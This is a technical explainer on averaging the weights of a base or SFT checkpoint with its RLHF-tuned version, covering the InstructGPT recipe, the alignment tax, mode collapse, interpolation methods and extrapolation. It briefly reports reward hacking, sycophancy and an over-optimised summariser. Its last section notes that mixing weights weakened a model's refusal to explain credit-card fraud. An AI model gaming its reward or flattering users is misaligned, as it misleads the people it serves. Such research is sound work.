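# Averaging the weights of a base model and its RLHF-tuned version to recover pre-training behaviour

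## What RLHF changes in a language model, and what averaging is meant to recover

Developers of chat assistants usually start with a language model trained only to predict text, then train it further on human judgements of its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF makes a model much more useful, but the model can also get worse at tasks it used to handle, become overconfident, and produce less varied output. Weight averaging is an attempt to repair this damage with little computation. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into output. Averaging each weight's values from before and after RLHF produces a new model of the same size, which needs no further training and takes no more computation to run.

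What such an average restores depends on what each stage of training changed, and on which stage the earlier model comes from.

### From base model to tuned model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pre-training adjusts the weights until the tokens that actually come next, across a vast collection of text, get high probabilities. The result is a base model, which continues text whether or not the continuation does what the prompt asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from OpenAI's base model GPT-3. Given a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of further story assignments.

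"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" introduced InstructGPT and a recipe that much later work follows. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote the answers they would want to see, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. This produces the SFT checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights).

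Next comes the reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained the network on every pair in each ranking to minimise

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeller preferred, y_l the other answer, r the reward, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards correspond to an even chance that a labeller prefers either answer, and a gap of 2 corresponds to about an 88% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one.

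Then the reinforcement learning itself. Starting from the SFT checkpoint, the model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for the labellers, though, and enough training against it can yield answers that score well without doing what the labellers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty, a term that punishes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the SFT checkpoint. PPO then maximises the average of

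r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

where π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) the probability that the SFT checkpoint gives it. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as it was, that answer forfeits β × log 10, or about 2.3β, of its reward. What comes out at the end is the tuned model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative to PPO that needs no separately trained reward model. As *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises it, DPO refines the language model through a loss built on the Bradley–Terry model, the same rule that converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses another alternative, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps the reward model but replaces PPO with repeated rounds of sampling several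 answers per prompt, selecting the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuning on the selected answers.

For the 175-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute for pre-training, 4.9 for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning. SFT and reinforcement learning together therefore used less than 2% as much compute as pre-training. This is some reason to hope that whatever the model lost is still easy to recover, though compute is a crude measure of how much a network has changed.

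### The alignment tax

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT models' outputs contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

After PPO, the models scored below GPT-3 on standard academic tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), picking the sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of earlier abilities that comes with preference training. They worried that if alignment reduces capability, developers have a reason to use the unaligned model.

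Their own remedy was to continue pre-training during RLHF by adding a term to the objective, γ × log π_RL(x) averaged over pre-training text x, so that each update raised both the reward and the probability of ordinary text. This variant, PPO-ptx, reduced the performance drops on every test. It beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked its answers about as much as those of plain PPO.

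They also tried the simpler fix of raising the KL penalty, but reward fell a lot, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Measuring the penalty against GPT-3 instead of the model from which PPO began gave similar results. So holding a model closer to its starting point does not necessarily restore what it lost. Averaging also pulls a model towards its starting point, so it was not guaranteed to work either.

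Averaging does have one clear advantage over PPO-ptx, which is that it requires only the two sets of weights. PPO-ptx mixes in pre-training text, which is often not public, as Lin and colleagues point out.

### Variety, calibration and sycophancy

Preference training can change a model in ways that test scores don't capture. One is mode collapse, where a model mostly gives the same few answers when many would be reasonable. For example, a model asked repeatedly for a random number between 0 and 100 might mostly answer 97. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on gwern.net, extends the idea to style, citing models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry.

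Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 95% probability to each answer in a batch and gets 70% of them right, its calibration error on that batch is 25 percentage points. Pre-training encourages good calibration, at least for next tokens, because the training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. Rewarding the model for a single good answer does not encourage calibration in this way.

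Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to believe or want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. For example, a user writes that seven eights are surely 54, and the model agrees. Sometimes a model goes along with a mistaken user for other reasons. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons. They suspected that the training set contained too few prompts with false premises, an explanation that doesn't involve a reward for agreeing.

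### The 2022 dispute over mode collapse

The belief that RLHF in particular causes mode collapse owes a good deal to one forum post, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), from an AI safety company. Its original title ended in "due to RLHF". The post compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model that follows instructions, with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. To the question "are bugs real?" text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply each time, to the effect that there is no one answer, and many individual tokens had probabilities above 99%. For a random integer from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. (A reader who reran the bugs question measured the "there is no one answer" opening at about 36% and a plain "Yes" at about 38%, so that example was less extreme than it first looked.)

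The most useful experiment in *Mysteries of mode collapse* varies the temperature, a sampling setting that flattens a model's probabilities above 1 and sharpens them below 1. If preference training had merely sharpened the probabilities, a higher temperature should undo it. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text still followed the stock reply until it soon broke down into word salad. The favoured tokens were so much more probable than the rest that raising the temperature made sensible alternatives and nonsense more likely together. The post concludes that reversing the change would require information about what the next-word probabilities ought to be. An earlier checkpoint contains that kind of information, which is a decent argument for using one in the repair, although the post did not test averaging.

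The post's author later learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF, and announced this in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Replies there quote OpenAI's documentation, which describes the model as fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also reports that text-davinci-002 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF using PPO.

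This did not fully rule out RLHF as a cause. One commenter reported asking Jan Leike, a leader of the InstructGPT project, which models had written the top-rated outputs. He answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few samples from base models, if any. If some of the previously trained models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned its narrowness from their outputs. The original post also described a separate case, an OpenAI summariser that researchers had deliberately over-optimised against its reward model. Its summaries followed a single template, which included misspellings such as "postponees".

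A follow-up post on the same forum tested the RLHF model directly, comparing text-davinci-003's answers to number prompts with those of code-davinci-002, the base model behind both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. (The original comparison used davinci, which came from an older generation.) The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts the base model did not consistently spread its answers more widely, and on another prompt it spread them least. The post attributed this to RLHF's KL penalty, which is meant to keep outputs close to those of the starting model and which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. These results cannot settle the matter, because they came from a handful of prompts and an interface that revealed only some of the token probabilities. A later addition to the post also noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did show worse calibration after RLHF. Even so,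 the famous example is evidence about supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers and should not count as evidence about reinforcement learning.

### What "recovery" can mean

"Recovering pre-training behaviour" can mean any of three things, and a method can achieve one but not the others.

Averaging may be meant to restore lost abilities, such as the French translation that InstructGPT's training eroded. Benchmarks measure these abilities directly. Averaging may also be meant to restore the base model's probabilities, with a wider spread of answers where several are reasonable and confidence that tracks accuracy. A translation benchmark needs only one good output per sentence, so a model can regain its translation score and still pick 97 every time it is asked for a random number.

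People may also average the weights to remove a habit that the model picked up in preference training, such as sycophancy or needless hedging. When Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. GPT-3 didn't have this habit, but it answered wrongly that the pumpkin would attract the cannonball because pumpkins are strong magnets. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model had learned that preference.

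That comparison slightly favours InstructGPT, because nobody had set GPT-3 up to answer questions. Still, it illustrates a difficulty with removing unwanted behaviours by moving the weights back towards the base model. Preference training added good behaviours along with the bad, and averaging the weights has no built-in way to separate them.

### The average and its starting point

The formula is short:

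θ(α) = (1−α)θ_start + αθ_tuned

θ_tuned stands for all the weights of the tuned model and θ_start for all the weights of the starting checkpoint, the earlier of the two models. The mixing weight α is the tuned model's share. At α = 0 the formula returns the starting checkpoint, and at α = 1 the tuned model. If some weight is 0.20 in the starting checkpoint and 0.28 in the tuned model, then α = 0.25 sets it to 0.22. An equivalent form is θ(α) = θ_start + αΔ, where Δ is the weight difference, θ_tuned − θ_start: the average keeps a fraction α of everything that training changed.

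The method came to language models from image recognition. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, worked mainly with CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions from the web. CLIP can sort images into categories without special training, by checking whether a picture fits "a photo of a lemon" better than the same phrase with another noun. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, made it better at ImageNet and worse at related images of other kinds, such as sketches, sculptures and objects in odd settings. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, a method they named WiSE-FT, removed the conflict:

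| CLIP model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning (α = 0) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| After fine-tuning (α = 1) | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The average outperformed both original models on both measures. This is surprising, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging two networks that started from different random weights gives a classifier no better than chance. The method seems to work because fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights. Wortsman and colleagues found that at every α, the averaged model was at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of the two original models' accuracies. They relate this to linear mode connectivity, meaning that every model on the straight line between two sets of weights performs about as well as the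 models at the ends. They also found that the two CLIP models erred on different images and that each tended to be more confident on the kind of image it handled better, which helps when the two are combined. Their analysis of confidence covers the simple case in which only the last layer changes, where averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the outputs.

Their experiments covered only image classification, which CLIP could already do before fine-tuning. A base language model, by contrast, is a poor assistant, so an average weighted heavily towards it may lose much of what the model learned in SFT. This is one argument for using the SFT checkpoint as the starting point instead of the base model.

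"Before RLHF" is therefore ambiguous in this literature. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the base model OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT, a collection of chat conversations, and averaged the RLHF-tuned model with that SFT checkpoint. They also measured the alignment tax relative to the SFT checkpoint, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had reported losses relative to GPT-3, a base model. An ability lost during SFT counts towards the tax in the InstructGPT comparison but not in Lin's, and averaging with the SFT checkpoint may not restore it. If variety also narrows during SFT, as it apparently did in text-davinci-002, only an average that includes the base model brings in weights from before the narrowing.

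## Choosing two checkpoints and averaging their weights

The choice of starting checkpoint often depends on what the developer has released. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, needed both tuned models and the SFT checkpoints they were trained from. They found that the developers of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Gemma and Qwen had not published their SFT checkpoints, and used twelve other models instead. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged the released chat versions of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 with their base models. Their weight difference Δ therefore includes the changes from all training after pre-training, including SFT, while Zheng's includes only the changes from preference training.

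### The procedure

1. **Confirm that one checkpoint descends from the other.** Names are a poor guide. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and v0.2 look like two versions of one model, but they come from different base models, and Zheng and colleagues got a collapsed model when they extrapolated from one to the other.
2. **Match the architecture, tokenizer and special tokens.** Every tensor (a named block of weights, such as one layer's attention matrix) needs a counterpart of the same shape, and each token number must stand for the same piece of text in both models. If the developers added chat markers during tuning, the tuned model's embedding table, which holds one vector per token, has rows with nothing to average against. The simplest fix is to copy those rows from the tuned model.
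3. **Average tensor by tensor, with one α throughout.** (Some methods use different ratios for different layers.) Hu and colleagues used MergeKit, an open-source tool, and the averaging needs no GPU.
4. **Keep one chat template for all tests.** A chat template is the set of markers that show a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the tuned model gets its template and the base model gets plain text, the results mix the effect of the weights with the effect of the format. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, avoided this by using no template for any model.
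5. **Sweep α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1,** as Hu and colleagues did. This gives nine averages and the two original models.
6. **Evaluate both ends under the same settings as the averages.** Published scores for the original models may come from a different prompt or a different number of worked examples, and such differences can easily be larger than the effect of averaging.

### Linear and spherical averaging

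Linear averaging is the formula already given, θ(α) = (1−α)θ_start + αθ_tuned. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which Hu and colleagues used for their main results, comes from computer animation, where it produces smooth rotations. It treats each set of weights as an arrow and swings from one to the other along an arc:

θ(α) = [sin((1−α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_start + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_tuned

Ω is the angle between the two arrows, and its cosine is θ_start · θ_tuned divided by the product of their lengths.

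If a model has only two weights, with θ_start = (3, 4) and θ_tuned = (4, 3), both weight vectors have length 5. At α = 0.5 the linear average is (3.5, 3.5), with length 4.95, because the straight line between two points on a circle passes inside the circle. For SLERP, cos Ω = 24/25, so Ω is about 16.3° and both coefficients are 0.505. The result is (3.54, 3.54), with length 5. At α = 0.25 linear averaging gives (3.25, 3.75) and SLERP gives (3.28, 3.78).

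So the results of the two methods differ mainly in length, and the difference shrinks as the angle does. When the arrows have equal length, the linear midpoint is cos(Ω/2) times as long as the SLERP midpoint, which is 0.99 at 16° and 0.999 at 5°. At exactly 0°, the SLERP formula divides zero by zero, so software has to use linear averaging instead. A tuned model usually points in almost the same direction as its starting checkpoint, so the choice of method should rarely matter. On MMLU-Pro, a test of ten-option questions from 14 fields, Hu and colleagues report that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 at α = 0.5 scored 44.07% with SLERP and 44.04% with linear averaging.

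Hitit and colleagues compared six methods for merging many tuned models at once, using up to twelve checkpoints of the same base model. Only the simplest method, task arithmetic, reliably improved on the base model. It adds scaled weight differences to the base. With a single tuned model, it reduces to θ_start + αΔ, which is linear averaging.

### When the tuned model is an adapter

Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A. If W has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, B is d₁ × k and A is k × d₂, with k much smaller than either. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the tuned matrix is W + BA. Averaging it with the original gives

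θ(α) = (1−α)W + α(W + BA) = W + αBA

Averaging is therefore the same as multiplying the adapter's product by α. Nobody needs to store a second full model, and changing α takes one multiplication.

One easy mistake is to multiply both A and B by α, which scales their product by α². An intended α of 0.5 then applies only a quarter of the adapter's update. W is the checkpoint the adapter was trained on, which may not be the base model. If someone trained a DPO adapter on an SFT checkpoint, setting α to 0 returns the SFT checkpoint.

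When SFT and preference training each have their own adapter on the same base W, the average is W + (1−α)B₁A₁ + αB₂A₂. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses this formula to blend models with opposite styles, such as polite and impolite. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately gives a different result.

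### Testing the line between two models

Any two models of the same shape have an average, but the average may produce nonsense. The standard check is to measure the loss at several points between the two models and look for a bump. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, define the loss barrier as

B = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − (1−α)L(θ_start) − αL(θ_tuned) ]

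where L is the loss on a fixed set of examples. In words, B is the largest rise above the straight line between the end values. Two models are linearly mode connected if B is close to zero. With accuracy in place of loss the signs flip, and the test is whether the averaged model ever falls below the line.

Other definitions of the barrier can give different results for the same pair. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) takes the highest error among 30 evenly spaced points, subtracts the mean error of the two ends, and counts anything under 2 percentage points as a pass. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) counts only a rise above the worse end. Suppose the starting checkpoint has a loss of 3.0, the tuned model 2.0, and the average at α = 0.2 again 3.0, with no larger rise elsewhere. The straight line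 is at 2.8 there, so the barrier measured from it is 0.2. The barrier is 0.5 by Frankle's definition and zero when measured from the worse end.

Frankle's definition suited their experiments, where the two networks were about equally good. A base model and its tuned version usually aren't, and then even a straight line counts as a barrier. In this example, the barrier would be 3.0 minus the mean, 2.5, which is 0.5. Tran's definition is the right one for averaging a base model with its tuned version.

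The choice of test matters at least as much, as Hu and colleagues' sweep of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 shows. IFEval checks whether a model's answers obey explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count.

| α | IFEval, linear | IFEval, SLERP | MMLU-Pro, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 29.4% | 29.4% | 43.6% |
| 0.2 | 23.1% | 35.5% | 44.8% |
| 0.4 | 27.0% | 44.9% | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 51.4% | 45.5% |
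| 0.6 | 32.7% | 53.4% | 45.6% |
| 0.8 | 36.4% | 58.0% | 45.7% |
| 1 (tuned model) | 71.4% | 71.4% | 43.1% |

Every average scores above the straight line on MMLU-Pro, but the linear average at α = 0.8 is about 27 points below it on IFEval. The IFEval swings are hard to attribute to the weights, since the linear and SLERP versions score within about 0.2 points of each other on MMLU-Pro at every α. IFEval itself may be unstable for these models. At α = 0.5, the two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 have identical scores on MMLU-Pro and two other benchmarks but score 20.0% and 24.8% on IFEval.

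Llama-3.1-8B is a clearer example. Its IFEval score under SLERP rises steadily but slowly to only 39.2% at α = 0.9, then jumps to 73.0% for the tuned model. A straight line between the two original models' scores would give 66.5% at α = 0.9. A pair of models can therefore pass on exam questions but fail badly on following instructions, so anyone who wants a usable assistant should test both.

### Why shared ancestry helps, and when it is not enough

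Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of each of several image classifiers on the same data in different random orders, then tested networks with weights interpolated between the two copies. When they made the copies before any training, the error of the interpolated networks rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest classifier. When they first trained the classifier for part of the training run and then copied it, the error no longer rose. The small ResNet-20 needed 3% of its training before copying, and the larger ResNet-50 needed about 20%.

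Part of the explanation is the order of neurons. Tran and colleagues note that swapping neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. Two networks trained from different random initialisations can therefore learn similar features in different positions, and averaging them mixes unrelated neurons. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) warns that naive averaging can produce large barriers and develops a way to align such models first. A fine-tuned model keeps the neuron order of its starting checkpoint, so the two need no such alignment before averaging.

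Starting from the same random weights is not enough to make two models safe to average, as Frankle's copies show. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) also found barriers between image models trained from the same random start, but none between models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. On ordinary photographs, the distance between two fine-tuned models (the square root of the summed squared differences in weights) was 193, compared with 815 for two models trained from random weights. On chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, so distance is at best a rough guide to whether there is a barrier between two models.

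All of this evidence compares two models trained from the same checkpoint, rather than a tuned model and the checkpoint it started from. Hu and colleagues cite Frankle's paper for the claim that fine-tuned models stay connected to their initial weights, which goes beyond what Frankle and colleagues tested. The direct evidence comes from the CLIP experiment by Wortsman and colleagues and from Hu's sweeps, with the exceptions on IFEval.

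Long training and high learning rates are plausible causes of failure because both let the weights move further, but the evidence is indirect. When Frankle and colleagues gave every pair of copies the full training time regardless of when they split, the barriers in two small image networks did not change, which is weak evidence against long training as a cause. Zheng and colleagues found that a higher learning rate or more passes through the data reduced the gains from extrapolation, but they did not test for a barrier between the two models.

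Averaging can also fail outright when both checkpoints come from the same base model. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) measures loss along the straight lines between the weights of several LoRA-tuned versions of one base model, using the correct final answers to grade-school maths problems. The loss changed steadily between some pairs, but between a DPO model and one trained with a method called RIFT it climbed steeply past the midpoint, reaching 8.64, compared with 2.25 for the RIFT model. The measure exaggerates the problem because it scores the bare answer immediately after the question, whereas the DPO model normally writes a long solution first. The paper acknowledges the effect of length but still concludes that averaging destroys the solution. A fairer test would score complete answers of the kind each model normally writes.

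### Chat tokens, precision and routers

Three practical problems are worth checking for before trusting the results of a sweep. Most of the reasoning below is inferred from how the models work, not drawn from experiments on averaged chat models.

Some base models reserve vocabulary entries for chat markers that never occurred in the pre-training text, so the embedding vectors for those tokens are little more than their random initial values. Averaging at α = 0.5 gives these values the same weight as the ones learned in tuning. The averaged model might then miss the end of the user's turn or fail to stop when its answer is complete, which would lower its score on a test like IFEval. Comparing the vectors in the two checkpoints should reveal the problem, and copying the tuned model's vectors into the averaged model should fix it.

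Low numerical precision can erase small differences between weights. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.2, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.001 apart. If training moved a weight by one such step, averaging at α = 0.3 should move it by 0.0003, but bfloat16 can't represent that change, so the weight rounds back to its base value. At α = 0.7 it rounds to the tuned value. Weights like this all switch from base to tuned near α = 0.5 instead of changing gradually. Computing the average in 32-bit precision helps only if the saved model and the evaluation also use it. Hu and colleagues ran all their models in bfloat16, so their sweeps include some of this rounding.

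A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel sub-networks, called experts, in a layer and a router that scores them for each token and activates only the top few. Tran and colleagues point out that this selection is discontinuous. Suppose that, for the same input, the starting checkpoint's router scores two experts 2.0 and 1.0, and the tuned router scores them 1.0 and 1.8. Averaging the routers' weights averages these scores, so the merged router selects the first expert until α reaches about 0.56, then switches abruptly to the second. Many such switches could make the results of a sweep over α jagged.

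The models in Tran's study were trained independently, so their experts were also in different orders and had to be matched. A tuned model inherits the order of its starting checkpoint, so only the problem of sudden switches should remain. A sensible check is to count how often the averaged router picks the same experts as each original.

### Going past the tuned model

The formula also allows α above 1. This is called extrapolation, and it exaggerates whatever training changed. It does the opposite of recovering pre-training behaviour, but it tests whether the direction of Δ is meaningful. The published results seem to conflict.

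Zheng and colleagues named their version ExPO. They write the step as θ_tuned + aΔ and try values of a from 0.1 to 0.5, which correspond to α from 1.1 to 1.5. They reason that preference training usually stops short of the best model in its direction, partly because the KL penalty holds it back. If how well a model satisfies people, Ω, is still rising at the tuned model, then for a small step

Ω(θ_tuned + aΔ) ≈ Ω(θ_tuned) + a ∇Ω(θ_tuned) · Δ

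and the last term, the slope of Ω along Δ times the size of the step, is positive. This approximation requires aΔ to be small.

Extrapolating from the SFT checkpoint improved all twelve of their models, which ranged from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. They measured this with AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to judge how often a model's answers beat reference answers. The largest gain was 10.1 percentage points, for InternLM2-20B. But GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, and after a correction for length that model gained only 2.4 points. The largest corrected gain was 4.5 points, for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2.

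In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on 20% of a preference dataset. Extrapolation raised its score on the corrected measure from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of a model trained on the full dataset. With 40% of the data, the gain was only 2 points, and even slight extrapolation made the answers much longer. They argue that Δ encoded a preference for length as well as quality, and that extrapolation magnified both.

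Hu and colleagues extrapolated Gemma-3-12B from its base model and found steady decline:

| α | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 39.8% | 0.533 |
| 1.1 | 75.4% | 55.1% | 38.4% | 0.548 |
| 1.5 | 58.8% | 33.9% | 29.5% | 0.608 |
| 2.0 | 10.3% | 0.6% | 11.6% | 0.672 |

By α = 2, the model's MMLU-Pro score is close to the 10% it would get by guessing. But the worst damage occurs well outside the range that Zheng and colleagues tried. At α = 1.1, the losses are under 2 points.

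The findings of the two studies also agree more than their headline results suggest. Zheng and colleagues tried extrapolating from a base model themselves, using Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and the reward model's scores fell. They attribute the drop to the direction of the step from base model to SFT checkpoint, which does not particularly optimise for human preferences, so there is no reason to expect going further along it to help.

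The size of Δ is another possible explanation. When Δ is measured from the base model, it includes the changes from SFT as well as preference training, so it is probably larger, and the same α takes a bigger step. If Δ were five times as large, α = 1.1 from the base model would overshoot by as much as α = 1.5 from the SFT checkpoint, and Zheng's approximation would fail at a much smaller α. Their finding that more aggressive training reduces the gains fits this explanation, but it fits their explanation about length equally well.

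Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis provide some evidence that distance matters. They extrapolated along lines between pairs of LoRA-tuned Llama 2 models, each pair trained towards opposite styles. The style changed predictably until α reached about 2, and beyond that the models became sharply worse at predicting ordinary text. For a base model and its chat version, the limit on α presumably depends on the length of Δ, but Hu and colleagues do not report that length, and Zheng and colleagues assume in their derivation that it is small.

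Size may well explain part of the difference, but the evidence doesn't separate its effect from that of direction, or from the effect of using different measures (mainly preference in one study, accuracy and calibration in the other). A direct comparison would use one model family with a public base model, SFT checkpoint and tuned model. It would extrapolate from the base model and the SFT checkpoint by the same distance, instead of the same α, and run the same tests on both resulting models. If the model extrapolated from the base still did worse, size could not be the whole explanation.

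## Why an averaged model can act like one trained with a stronger KL penalty

Zheng and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty holds preference training back, so they tried extrapolating the weights beyond the tuned model. If they are right, moving along the line between the two models should work much like changing the penalty. For an idealised model the two are exactly equivalent, so mixing the starting checkpoint and the tuned model equally gives the model that training with twice the penalty would have produced. Real weight averages depart from this ideal in several ways.

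### The exact result

With π for the model in training and π_start for its starting checkpoint, the RLHF objective is the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

Suppose π could give any probability to any answer, without the limits of a real network. The best choice is then

π_β(y|x) = π_start(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra β of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

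To see why this is the best choice, solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective. The π_start terms cancel, leaving

β log Z(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_β(y|x) )

The first term is the same for every model. The second, averaged over answers sampled from π, is −β times the KL divergence of π from π_β. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π_β are identical.

Now mix the log-probabilities of the two models, with weight 1−α on the starting checkpoint and α on π_β. Adding log-probabilities means multiplying probabilities, so before normalisation each answer gets

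π_start^(1−α) · [π_start · exp(r/β)]^α = π_start · exp(αr/β)

This is the formula for the optimum again, with β/α in place of β. The mixture is the best model for a doubled penalty at α = 0.5, a fivefold penalty at α = 0.2, and a halved penalty at α = 2. Mixing doesn't require knowing the reward, because the ratio between the two models' probabilities contains it, up to a constant. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives this result from the known formula for the optimum.

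The result's meaning depends on which checkpoint is averaged with the tuned model. With the SFT checkpoint, the mixture trades the learned reward against distance from the model RLHF started from. With a base model, the algebra still works because log(π_tuned/π_base) can stand in for the reward. But that ratio reflects everything that changed after pre-training, including the habit of answering questions at all, so a "stronger penalty" also pulls the model back towards plain text prediction.

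### Mixing one token at a time

There are far too many possible answers to compute Z(x). Liu and colleagues therefore mix the two models at each token:

next-token probabilities = softmax[ (1−α)·h_start + α·h_tuned ]

The h's are the two models' logits for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Each model's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by a constant shared by all tokens, so mixing logits is the same as mixing log-probabilities.

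Mixing the two models token by token only approximates the optimum for whole answers. Suppose every answer has two tokens, and both models start with A or B with equal probability. After A they agree completely. After B, the starting checkpoint gives C a probability of 0.9 and D 0.1, and the tuned model gives C 0.1 and D 0.9. Taking an equally weighted geometric mean at each token leaves answers that start with A at 50%. Taking it over whole answers gives BC and BD √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 each before normalisation, while the answers that start with A keep a total of 0.5. After normalisation, their share rises to 62.5%. Token-by-token mixing doesn't produce this increase because it sets the first token's probabilities before comparing the models on the second.

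### Comparing mixtures with retrained models

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training new models with penalties of β/α and comparing them with the corresponding mixtures. In a toy experiment, they trained a small summariser with PPO, using an artificial reward based only on whether a summary was between 40 and 50 tokens long. For α from 0 to 2, mixtures and retrained models produced summaries with similar rewards and lengths. Summary quality fell as the reward rose, which is expected when the reward ignores content.

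A more realistic experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model trained on human preferences, and six values of α from 0.5 to 10. Google's PaLM 2 judged pairs of summaries for 1,000 posts, and the mixtures and retrained models generally had similar win rates, even well above α = 1. The experiment also measured how often each model gave a higher average log-probability to the summary that people preferred. These rates were close at small α but diverged above 1. The approximation is therefore safest for α between 0 and 1, the range that matters for recovering earlier behaviour.

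These experiments may also help explain why results on extrapolation conflict. The summariser trained by reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 improved when α went above 1, and retraining with a weaker penalty confirmed that the original penalty had been too strong. But a DPO version trained with the same β did better with α below 1. Whether extrapolation helps may therefore depend partly on how strongly the original training constrained the model.

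In two demonstrations, a model's answers changed with α. The first used Zephyr-7B, an open chat model trained with DPO. Asked how to make a fake credit card, its SFT checkpoint gave instructions. At α = 1/6, the mixture said it did not condone crime but still offered a general overview. The tuned model refused, and far above α = 1 the refusals became incoherent. The second used PaLM 2, trained with RLHF to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding new ones. Near α = 0 the mixture invented arguments, at α = 2 it kept to the list, and at α = 5 it copied the list word for word and produced garbled text. These are single examples, and the PaLM 2 model's RLHF used only 60 training prompts, but they fit the idea that α controls how strongly the reward influences the model.

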